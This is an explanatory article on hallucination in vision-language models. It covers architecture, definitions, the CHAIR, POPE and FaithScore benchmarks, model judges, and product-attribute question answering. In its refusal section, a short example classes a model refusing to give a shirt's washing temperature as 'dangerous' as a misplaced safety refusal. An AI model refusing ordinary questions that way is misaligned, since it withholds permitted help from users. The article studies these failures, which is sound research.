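# Hallucination and unanswerable questions in vision-language models

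## What does a vision-language model do, and what counts as hallucination?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text as output. People use these models to caption photographs, read documents, answer questions about a scene and fill in product catalogues. Much of what the models write is correct, but some of it has no basis in the source, meaning the image and any text that came with the question. Researchers call this hallucination. A closely related failure is out-of-context answering, where a model gives a substantive answer to an unanswerable question, meaning one that the source does not settle.

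### From an image to an answer

The usual design has three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe compactly. An image encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small patch of the picture: $V = E(x)$. A projector $P$ converts each patch vector to the format that the language model works with: $Z = P(V)$. The language model $f$ then receives the projected patches, followed by the question $q$, "exactly as if they were token embeddings". A token is a word or piece of a word, and its embedding is the vector that stands for it. The probability of an answer $a$ is therefore

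$$p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\, \mathrm{emb}(q)]).$$

The parts differ greatly in size. In the largest system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. They trained only the projector. Other developers train all the parts together, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL, a widely used open model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector in its successor compresses the picture by merging each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, and features from several encoder layers also enter the language model at several depths.

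The language model passes every token through a stack of layers and computes a vector, called the hidden state, for the token at each layer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) studies a small text-only model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. Image tokens start out unlike text tokens and become more similar in later layers. Lee and colleagues compared the average image token with the average text token by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.02 where the tokens enter the model, 0.46 at layer 12, and 0.91 at layer 77, near the end of the stack.

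The run has two stages, which *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls prefill and decode. In prefill the model processes the image tokens and the question. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next step. At every step the last layer yields a score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

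$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the model favours the top scores. Suppose someone asks for a shirt's washing temperature and only three tokens are possible, with invented scores: "30" scores 2, "40" scores 1, and "not", the start of "not stated", scores 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, so the model writes "30" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one answer in eleven begins with "not". A common variant, top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. That set includes "not" at $p = 0.95$ but not at $p = 0.9$, because "30" and "40" already add up to 0.91. At $p = 0.9$, the model can therefore never begin its answer with "not".

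The photo affects the answer only through the scores, and no step in this procedure compares the finished answer with the photo. Researchers test how much the photo matters by removing it and asking the question again.

Training sets the scores, usually through pre-training on a vast corpus, then instruction tuning, then alignment with human preferences (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *MoHoBench*). Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the output its developers want. Preference training uses ranked responses, usually pairs, to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one.

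### One listing, six questions

Product listings are a good test case because they contain both text and images, and often neither has the information needed to answer a question. In an invented example, a shirt listing has the title "Men's striped long-sleeve shirt" and the description "Soft cotton shirt for everyday wear". Its only photo shows the front of a blue shirt with white stripes and a buttoned collar, on a wooden hanger. The shirt has no hood, and no care label is visible.

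| Question | Evidence | Supported answer | Contradicted answer | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is it? | Photo | Blue with white stripes | Red | Blue, and also sold in green |
| What fabric is it? | Description | Cotton | Polyester | Organic cotton |
| What pattern does it have? | Photo and title | Striped | Checked | Striped, with the stripes woven in |
| What temperature should I wash it at? | None | The listing gives no temperature | The description specifies 30 °C | 30 °C |
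| What is the hood's lining? | Photo, against the premise | The shirt has no hood | Fleece | None: any lining implies a hood |
| Is it stylish? | None that could settle it | That is a matter of taste | None | Yes, very |

Only one of the two words in "organic cotton" is supported, so a checker has to judge individual claims rather than whole answers. An answer to the washing question is contradicted only if the model makes a claim about the listing itself, because "30 °C" alone doesn't conflict with anything in the photo or the text.

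### Faithful to the source, true in the world

Definitions of hallucination differ on whether that bare "30 °C" counts. The standard definition comes from research on text generation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The hallucination is intrinsic if the output contradicts the source ("polyester") and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it ("30 °C"). The survey uses "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the source and "factuality" to mean agreement with the facts.

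An answer can be true and still unfaithful to the source. If the label inside the collar, out of the camera's view, reads 30 °C, the model's answer is true. It still counts as a failure because nothing in the source supports it, and the model could have given the same answer for a shirt that needs a cold wash. The shop that publishes the answer cannot tell whether it is true without finding the label.

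*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often such guesses are true. Trained annotators marked up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of these were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. The systems were far weaker than today's, so the rates do not carry over. Even then, the pretrained models had the highest share of true additions. In one true addition, a model correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, although the article did not mention the year.

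Maynez and colleagues accept true additions if they improve the summary, but report that researchers have no consensus on this. Accepting them is reasonable for a news summary, where background helps the reader, but much less so for a catalogue, where a buyer takes "30 °C" as information about this particular shirt.

A strict standard still allows inference. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything that follows from the document, as hallucination. A model can conclude from "cotton" that the shirt contains plant fibre, but not that it tolerates a 40 °C wash. Cotton often tolerates that temperature, but the shirt's dye or finish might not.

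In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the disagreement about what counts as hallucination comes from unstated choices. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call that a hallucination, while someone who studies general question answering may call it correct. They therefore argue that any definition must specify a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. In the shirt example, such a policy is needed if the title says "striped" but the photo shows checks.

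Their definition is narrower than the one in Ji and colleagues' survey. Each claim is true, false or unknown relative to the reference world, and an output is a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. If the listing is the reference, "30 °C" is unknown and the model has not hallucinated. This reserves the term for mistaken beliefs about the world, but a model could then invent a washing temperature for every shirt whose listing omits one, and none would count as a hallucination. The broader definition, which covers any generated content that the source contradicts or does not support, is more useful for product questions.

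### Objects, attributes and relations

Researchers also sort hallucinations by what the model got wrong. *UHP Detection* (2026) lists the common categories as object existence, attributes and relations. In an object error, the model describes something that is not in the image, such as a tie on the shirt. In an attribute error, it gives a real object the wrong property, such as short sleeves on the shirt. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model calling a blue dress red. In a relation error, the model misstates where objects are relative to each other, such as by describing the hanger as lying beside the shirt.

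Papers define these categories differently. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, class a wrong count as an object-level error, while *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* classes it as an attribute error. *HalluScope* (2026) uses twelve types and splits counting errors between two of them. Misjudging how many buttons a shirt has would be an attribute error, and misjudging which of two shirts has more buttons would be a relation error. Some newer taxonomies add categories for conflicts between the image and the text, and for scenes that defy common sense.

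Error rates by category are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks, but they are more informative within a single study. *HALP* (2026) reports average hallucination rates over eight models of 11.92% for attributes, 7.94% for objects and 6.06% for relations. The highest rate is for attributes, which is a problem for shops because most product questions ask about them.

When a model generates an image from text, the prompt becomes the source and the image becomes the output to check. Chen and colleagues use the same levels of hallucination in both directions, so drawing a triangular clock when the prompt asks for an oval one is an attribute error. However, a detail can't count as hallucination just because the prompt doesn't mention it. A prompt for "a blue striped shirt" doesn't specify the collar, the buttons or the background, and the model has to draw something in each place. Only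 a conflict with the prompt or with established knowledge can count. In older work on images, "hallucination" had a positive sense. Ji and colleagues trace the word to research on sharpening low-resolution pictures, where the aim was to invent plausible detail.

### Questions that the source cannot settle

The last three questions about the shirt are unanswerable for different reasons, and they match three of the four types that Zhu and colleagues define for questions about images.

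- **Missing evidence.** The answer exists but lies outside the source, like the washing temperature. Zhu and colleagues call such questions context dependent, and give the example of asking why elephants have gathered by the water when the picture offers no reason.
- **False premise.** The question assumes something that the source contradicts, like the hood. A good reply corrects the assumption.
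- **Subjective judgement.** No further photo or text would settle whether the shirt is stylish.
- **Vague reference.** The question does not pick out what it is about. None of the six has this fault, but "What is that thing for?" would.

Whether a question can be answered depends on the source as well as the wording. A second photo showing the care label would make the washing question answerable. Without the description, the fabric question would become unanswerable, since cotton and a good imitation can rarely be told apart in a photo.

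Whether a question is unanswerable should not depend on how much the person checking knows. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, collected questions to which at least one annotator had responded with a phrase such as "don't know" or "not sure". They had to separate questions that nobody could answer from the picture ("What is his occupation?") from questions that the annotator could not answer but a model might ("What city is this scene in?"). A model that correctly names the city from a recognisable skyline has used the evidence in the picture, but a benchmark that accepts only "I don't know" would mark it wrong.

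The phrase "out of context" has two meanings. In product research, it describes a question whose answer is not in the supplied source, and *MoEMoE* (Verma, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way to name the problem. A model that answers such a question has failed to detect that the source lacks the answer. Elsewhere, out-of-context reasoning is the ability to draw inferences from facts that were in the training data but are not in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the original demonstration, from 2023, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model replied in German.

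### Two kinds of refusal

A model that does notice can abstain, which means withholding an answer for any stated reason or none. The reason matters. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, distinguish evidence-based refusal, where the model points to missing, ambiguous or contradicted evidence, from safety refusal, where it treats the request as harmful. A refusal that gives neither reason is generic. Asked about the washing temperature, a model might reply in any of these ways:

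- "The listing does not give a washing temperature." This is an evidence-based refusal.
- "I can't help with that, as it could be dangerous." This is a safety refusal, and a misplaced one.
- "I'm unable to answer." This is a generic refusal.
- "I can't tell from the listing, but 30 °C should be fine." Suresh and colleagues class this as an attempted answer, because the model commits to a temperature in spite of the disclaimer.

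The shop can learn what to fix only from the first. Each of the first three would raise a plain count of refusals by the same amount.

The broader literature on abstention uses different categories. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sets three criteria for whether a language model should answer: the query can be answered as it stands, the model is confident enough in its response, and answering would not go against human values. Under this scheme, complete failure on any one criterion is enough for full abstention. The washing question shows why the first two should be kept separate. A model may give "30" a high probability because so many garments carry that number, even though the listing contains no temperature. Wen and colleagues would place the question about style under human values, where they put requests for personal opinions, whereas Suresh and colleagues count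 declining a judgement that the image cannot support as evidence-based.

Some evidence suggests that the grounds for abstaining are also partly distinct inside a model. For each of the three grounds, Itai and colleagues used shared templates to build 64 pairs of questions in which only one question called for abstention. They then computed a direction for each ground by taking the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. At the layers where the directions worked best, the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.09 (ambiguous and harmful questions) to 0.19 (missing knowledge and harmful questions). These values are small but well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in 2,560 dimensions.

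The overlap affected the model's answers. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction from its hidden states, a model that had failed to recognise a made-up film character invented an actress who had played her. They tested only two small text-only models, so it is unknown how far the same geometry holds in a model that also takes images.

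## How is a description checked against the image?

A full description of a photo contains dozens of separate claims, and hardly any photo comes with a complete record of what it shows, so automatic checks have to simplify. The oldest checks test only whether the objects named in the text are in the image. Newer ones also cover colours, counts and positions, but they rely on another model, which also makes mistakes.

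### Counting absent objects

The usual measure for captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). Until then, researchers had mostly scored captions by their similarity to captions that people wrote, so a caption that mentioned an invented object could outscore one that didn't. For a photo of a woman talking on a phone, a caption that said she was sitting on a bench scored 0.87 on one standard similarity measure, although the photo showed no bench, while a caption that didn't mention a bench scored 0.54.

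CHAIR has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose a caption reads "A woman sits at a dining table with a laptop, a cup and a book", and the photo shows no book. One of the five objects is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 20%. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ counts the whole caption as a failure, whether one object is absent or four. In a set of ten five-object captions where the book is the only error, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/50, or 2%, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/10, or 10%. Because $\text{CHAIR}_i$ pools the objects from all captions, long captions count for more. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Tian and Xie, 2026) uses a variant that calculates the share of invented objects separately for each image. If a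 model names four objects and one of them, a shrimp, is invented, the share for that image is 25%.

A program finds the objects in a caption by matching its words against a fixed list. The list holds the 80 object types that annotators labelled in MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photos, plus synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it appears in the image's labels or in a caption someone wrote for it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both because the labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave things out of captions.

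CHAIR's list of objects includes ties but not shirts, hangers, collars or buttons. A model could describe the striped shirt from the product listing as red, hooded and hung on a brass hook, and CHAIR would count no errors. It would count one if the model mentioned a listed object that isn't in the image, such as a tie.

Word matching also produces false alarms. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that it counts "toilet seat" as a mention of a chair, and counts a remark about how a fruit display might appeal to "customers" as a claim that there is a person in the picture.

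A model's CHAIR score also depends heavily on how much it writes. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares two prompts that mean nearly the same thing, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". With the second prompt, captions from mPLUG-Owl, an early open model, nearly tripled in length, and the share that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. The change of prompt also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on $\text{CHAIR}_i$.

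Objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain tend to appear late in the caption. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested how well an object's position in the caption predicts that it is absent, without using the image. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen absent object gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen present one, where 50% is chance. Averaged over six models, relative position scored 80.5%. The best detector using the model's internal signals scored 81.3%.

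CHAIR scores depend on where researchers cut a caption off, because errors are most common in the later part of a long caption. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows 512 tokens. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) stops at 140, which removes that later part, so CHAIR scores from the two papers are not comparable.

A model can lower its CHAIR score by writing less. Kaul and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model gets a perfect score by naming one object correctly and answering "A natural scene" for every other image. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) therefore also reports a score that falls when a description leaves out objects that are present.

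Despite these faults, CHAIR is still widely used, often on old models. For example, *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 49.4% to 32.8% for LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), no measure of faithfulness has become standard, and researchers usually report CHAIR with POPE, a yes-or-no test.

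### Asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the effect of caption length. It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The common version uses 500 MSCOCO photos with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways:

- **Random:** any listed object that is not in the photo.
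- **Popular:** the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear alongside what the photo does show, such as a keyboard when the photo shows a laptop and a mouse.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about present objects and 100 about absent ones:

| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 95 | 30 |
| Model answers "no" | 5 | 70 |

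| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct answers | (95 + 70) / 200 | 82.5% |
| Precision: "yes" answers that are correct | 95 / 125 | 76% |
| Recall: present objects that get a "yes" | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.76 × 0.95 / (0.76 + 0.95) | 84.4% |
| Yes share: "yes" among all answers | 125 / 200 | 62.5% |

Half of the objects asked about are present, so a yes share well above 50% shows that a model tends to agree. Here 30 of the 35 errors are false "yes" answers. F1, the main POPE score, can obscure this tendency, because a model that always says "yes" still gets an F1 of 67%, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every popular and adversarial question, and LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl had yes shares of 97% to 99%. A yes share of 50% doesn't prove that a model is accurate, since answering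 by coin toss would also produce it.

The invented numbers are close to the real results on the popular questions (F1 83.5%, yes share 62.6%) for InstructBLIP, the best of the five early models. InstructBLIP's recall barely changed between the three settings, but its published scores imply that it said "yes" to about 16% of the random absent objects and 45% of the adversarial ones. The test's difficulty therefore depends almost entirely on which absent objects it includes.

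Li and colleagues present POPE as more stable than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, while its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four captioning prompts. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, and a model that does so scores about 67% however the question is worded.

The even split between present and absent objects also makes precision higher than it would be in practice, since most objects are absent from any given photo. If the model in the table were asked about 1,000 absent objects instead of 100 and still answered "yes" for 30% of them, its precision would fall from 76% to 24%. When Kaul and colleagues asked about all 80 object types for every image, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%.

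### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its answers from the MSCOCO labels, and some of those are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-annotate all 500 images and agree on each answer. Among the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, for instance, and parsley as broccoli. Among the questions with the official answer "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer, often because the original annotators had missed someone in the background. Another 4.3% were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear".

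Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. These are some of the largest changes, averaged over the three settings:

| Model | Yes share on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
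| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 87.9% (13) | 92.8% (5) |

The faulty "yes" labels had raised the scores of models that readily answer "yes" and lowered those of more careful ones. InternVL2.5-78B originally appeared to miss 254 of 1,500 present objects, but after the correction it missed 78 of about 1,180. The original F1 scores of all 17 models lay within 4.4 points of each other, a small spread for a test where nearly a quarter of the "yes" labels were wrong or debatable.

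Clean labels do not make the questions harder, and many of the models score above 90% on both present and absent objects. *DASH* (2025) introduces a harder set, DASH-B, with 1,341 images that lack the object in question and 1,341 that contain it. The images without the object were selected from those in which two models, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, had wrongly reported it. Other models correctly answered "no" for 96.0% of absent objects on POPE but only 48.6% on DASH-B, where their scores also varied far more. This selection makes DASH-B good for comparing models, but its error rates are not an estimate of how often models fail on ordinary photos.

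POPE also has no third answer for an object that the photo leaves unclear, which is what tests of abstention add.

### Checking each claim

Even with perfect labels, CHAIR and POPE cover only objects, while most questions about products concern attributes. Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, check a free-text answer in three steps:

1. ChatGPT separates the parts that describe the image from commentary and inference. It matched human annotators on 91% of sentence parts.
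2. ChatGPT breaks the descriptive parts into atomic facts, each about one object, attribute or relation.
3. A vision-language model decides whether the image supports each fact. The best of the candidates, LLaVA-1.5, was right 85% of the time.

A description's score is the share of its facts that match the image. For example, "A blue shirt with white stripes hangs on a metal hanger" contains six facts: there is a shirt, there is a hanger, the shirt is blue, its stripes are white, the hanger is metal, and the shirt hangs on it. The hanger in the photo is wooden, so five of the six match and the score is 0.83.

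FaithScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.48, much higher than CHAIR's 0.17, but it still accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in those ratings. LLaVA-1.5 checked the claims and also came first among the six models that Jing and colleagues ranked. This could have inflated its score, since it may approve claims that it would have made itself. Like CHAIR, FaithScore ignores omissions, so Jing and colleagues recommend reporting the length of the answers too.

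*THRONE* keeps the list of 80 objects but replaces word matching with language models. A vision-language model describes each photo, and text-only language models then answer whether the description implies that a given object is in the image. Three language models each answer three wordings of the question, and *THRONE* ignores the case unless all nine answers agree. It then checks the image labels to see whether the object is there. In a comparison with human judgement, the precision of the hallucination verdicts was 96% for *THRONE* and 91% for CHAIR.

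Across 11 models, the rank correlation between *THRONE* and POPE was only 0.2, so a model that does well on yes-or-no questions may still write unreliable descriptions. This is compatible with a check by Li and colleagues, in which InstructBLIP said "yes" to all 664 objects that its own captions mentioned, because a model can also say "yes" to objects that it would never have brought up. For example, LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on the back of a car without mentioning a traffic light, but said there was one when Kaul and colleagues asked.

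### Models as judges

Many recent papers skip the fixed lists and ask a general-purpose model to find the errors in a description. The results depend on the instructions. Suppose a model, given only the photo of the shirt, writes that the fabric is cotton:

- *SAVAA* (2026) tells the judge to mark only words that the image clearly contradicts, so "cotton" passes.
- *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) gives the judge a third verdict, "ambiguous", for claims that the image cannot settle, and does not count those as hallucinations. "Cotton" passes again.
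- *BalCapRL* (2026) requires that a person could point to the thing itself or to visible evidence for it. Puddles are enough for "the road is wet". "Cotton" fails unless the photo shows something that distinguishes it from an imitation.

These instructions reflect the same disagreement over whether unsupported claims count as hallucinations or only contradicted ones do. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), volunteers checked 111 claims from one set of machine-written captions against the images. They judged 78.4% of the claims supported and none contradicted, and were uncertain about 19.8%. The hallucination rate is therefore zero if only contradictions count, and about 20% if every claim needs support. To check a product description, the judge would also need the listing's text, which does mention cotton.

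Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with people on a small sample. In *HALP*, GPT-4 matched the human consensus on 97% of 200 examples. Such results do not carry over to other judges or images. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) found agreement of 95% for GPT-5.2, 75% for Qwen3-max and 67% for Gemini 3 Pro on 100 cases from aerial and satellite imagery. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89, 0.50 and 0.32 respectively.

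Raw agreement is especially misleading when errors are rare. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *HalDec-Bench*, collected human labels for about 104,000 caption sentences. GPT-5 made an error in 6.5% of its sentences and ShareGPT, an older captioner, in 26.6%. A judge that approved every GPT-5 sentence would agree with people 93.5% of the time and would never find an error. Saito and colleagues therefore report AUROC, here the probability that the judge scores a correct sentence above an incorrect one:

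| Judge | ShareGPT captions | GPT-4o captions | GPT-5 captions | Gemini 3 Pro captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 |

The judges in the study were good at finding errors in captions from older models but much worse at finding them in captions from newer ones. None scored above 62.2 on captions from Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro was close to chance when judging its own captions. The judges also tended to approve early sentences in a caption whether or not they were correct.

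This limits what a judge can establish about a strong model. If the judge finds few errors, the description may be accurate, or its errors may be too subtle for the judge to detect. A small test adds more uncertainty. MMHal-Bench, which many papers use, has 96 questions, and a GPT-4o judge scores each answer from 0 to 6.

### Long captions from recent models

Human annotators still find many errors in descriptions by recent models. For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro for long descriptions of 1,000 images, then paid annotators to correct every factual error and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Comparing the two versions shows exactly which words were wrong.

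| Type of image | Average length in words | Captions with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | 148 | 26% |
| Charts | 197 | 41% |
| Software screens | 196 | 68% |
| Film frames | 214 | 88% |
| Posters | 257 | 90% |

Length cannot explain all of this, since descriptions of charts and software screens were equally long. The most common errors also varied by image type: misread text in charts and software screens, wrong spatial relations in film frames and posters, and wrong colours and categories in nature photos. Everyday photos like those in MSCOCO, which CHAIR and POPE use, are probably among the easier cases for current models.

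Wang and colleagues then asked other models to mark the wrong words. Qwen3.5-397B had the best F1 on real errors, at 0.13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.07. On errors that the researchers had inserted into corrected captions, Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.61, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the inserted errors, and GPT-5.2 tried to spot them from the text alone, so that only errors that required looking at the image were kept. These were still far easier to find than real errors, possibly because a strong captioner makes mistakes where the image is hard to read, and a judge has the same difficulty there. Tests built from inserted errors can therefore separate current models clearly, with scores from 0.03 to 0.66, but still greatly overstate how well those models would check a real description.

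## How is an answer about a product checked against its picture and its text?

An answer about a product can draw on the photo, the title, the description or a mixture of them, whereas a caption draws only on the image. To check the answer, someone has to know which of these sources, if any, settles the question. The usual answer key is the shop's catalogue, which itself has gaps and errors.

### Weighing the photo against the text

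MoEMoE, the Amazon system that Verma and colleagues built, uses the question to set how much each source counts. Separate encoders turn the question, the product's text and its photo into three lists of vectors of the same length. A small extra layer then computes two weights from the question for each position in the list, $\alpha$ for the photo and $\beta$ for the text. The decoder, the part that writes the answer, receives the weighted sum

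$$e = \alpha I + \beta C$$

where $I$ stands for the photo's vectors and $C$ for the text's. For a question about the striped shirt's colour, a well-trained model should give the photo more weight. For a question about its fabric, the description should count for more. Training also pulls the question's vector towards those of the photo and the text, to help the model find the relevant part of each.

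No setting of the two weights represents a question that neither source answers. If neither the photo nor the text gives the washing temperature, the decoder still receives a mixture of the two and writes a value. In an appendix, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the model occasionally gives "absurd answers" that fit neither the description nor the image, and say it should indicate when a question is out of context instead of risking a wrong answer. They leave both problems to future work and measure neither, although the 38 attributes in one of their datasets include care instructions and lining, which a listing can omit.

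### Answering only when confident

Their main score does involve a form of abstention, though they do not call it that. Recall at 90% precision assumes that the system attaches a confidence score to each answer and withholds every answer below some threshold $\tau$. The threshold goes as low as it can while at least 90% of the remaining answers are right. Recall is then the share of all products that get a right answer:

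$$R_{90} = \max_{\tau:\ \text{precision}(\tau)\,\ge\,0.9}\ \frac{\text{right answers with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{products with a recorded value}}$$

Suppose a shop has 1,000 garments whose closure type (buttons, zip and so on) is on record. At the chosen threshold, the system answers for 205 of them and gets 185 right. It leaves the other 795 fields empty. Precision is 90.2%, recall is 18.5%, and coverage, the share of questions answered, is 20.5%.

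These are some of the results for kurtas, the long, loose shirts worn in South Asia, with those of an older system that extracts values from the text alone:

| Attribute | MoEMoE | Text-only extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Age range | 99.4% | 13.3% |
| Department | 98.6% | 87.9% |
| Fit | 95.7% | 41.6% |
| Colour | 87.7% | 74.8% |
| Sleeve type | 80.8% | 48.0% |
| Neck style | 74.5% | 48.0% |
| Care instructions | 48.7% | 24.6% |
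| Pattern | 32.6% | no result |
| Closure | 18.5% | no result |

A shop that accepts one error in ten could use MoEMoE to fill in age range, department and fit for nearly every kurta. It could also automate about half of the care instructions, but would need people to fill in most closures. For age range, the actual error rate is below 1%, since MoEMoE is right on 99.4% of products.

A system can score high without using the listing. If nearly all the kurtas are for adults, a system that always writes "adult" will do very well. The text-only extractor scores 13.3% on age range, which suggests that few listings state it in a form the extractor can find, so MoEMoE probably infers it from the photo or from what is usual for kurtas. A system can also score low when the evidence is available. The score for pattern is only 32.6%, although a photo normally shows the pattern, perhaps because the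 catalogue's pattern names are hard to tell apart.

The 90% guarantee covers only products whose value is on record, because the others have no answer to compare with. A system could confidently invent a washing temperature for every listing that lacks one without changing its score.

### Reference text with its own inventions

Even where a reference text exists, it may be wrong. In *Generating Faithful and Salient Text from Multimodal Data*, Hashem, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that the human-written advertisements in the two datasets they used contain a significant amount of hallucinated information. The House dataset pairs real-estate advertisements from Melbourne with photos and a structured list of facts about each house. The Product dataset pairs advertisements for 119,000 garments on a Chinese shopping site with one photo and a table of attributes for each garment.

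An advertiser who has seen the house can truthfully mention a quiet street that no photo shows. A model trained on such text has no source for this detail but learns to add similar ones anyway. Scores that compare generated text with the reference text then favour these additions. To avoid this, Hashem and colleagues checked each text against the photos claim by claim, much as FaithScore does, and counted a claim as hallucinated only if it appeared in neither the photos nor the structured data.

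Two groups at eBay clean the training data instead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment*, point out that a photo can't show that a garment is "100% cotton" or give a table's exact dimensions. They have a large vision-language model rewrite each product title and delete every attribute that the image neither shows nor implies. Nulli, Orshulevich and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale*, started from nearly 15 million listings, which they describe as noisy, incomplete or wrong. One model captioned each main photo, and a text-only model kept the seller's attributes that it could infer from the caption. Because this filter relies on the caption, it drops a correct collar type if the caption leaves out the collar, and it can approve a pocket that the caption invented.

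Both filters check only against the photo. That is right for a tool that drafts a listing from a photo, but it would remove "cotton" for the striped shirt, even though the shirt's description supports the word. A model that also receives the description needs a filter that checks against both the photo and the description.

### What a blank field means

An empty catalogue field can have at least three explanations, and each calls for a different response:

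| Blank field for the striped shirt | Reason | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Hood lining | The shirt has no hood | The attribute does not apply |
| Washing temperature | The listing does not give one | The value is not stated |
| Sleeve type | The seller skipped the field | Long, according to the title |

A scorer that treats every blank as "no value" counts the correct answer "long" as an error, while one that skips blanks does not penalize an invented washing temperature. Only someone who rereads the listing can tell the three cases apart, and rereading is expensive for a catalogue of millions.

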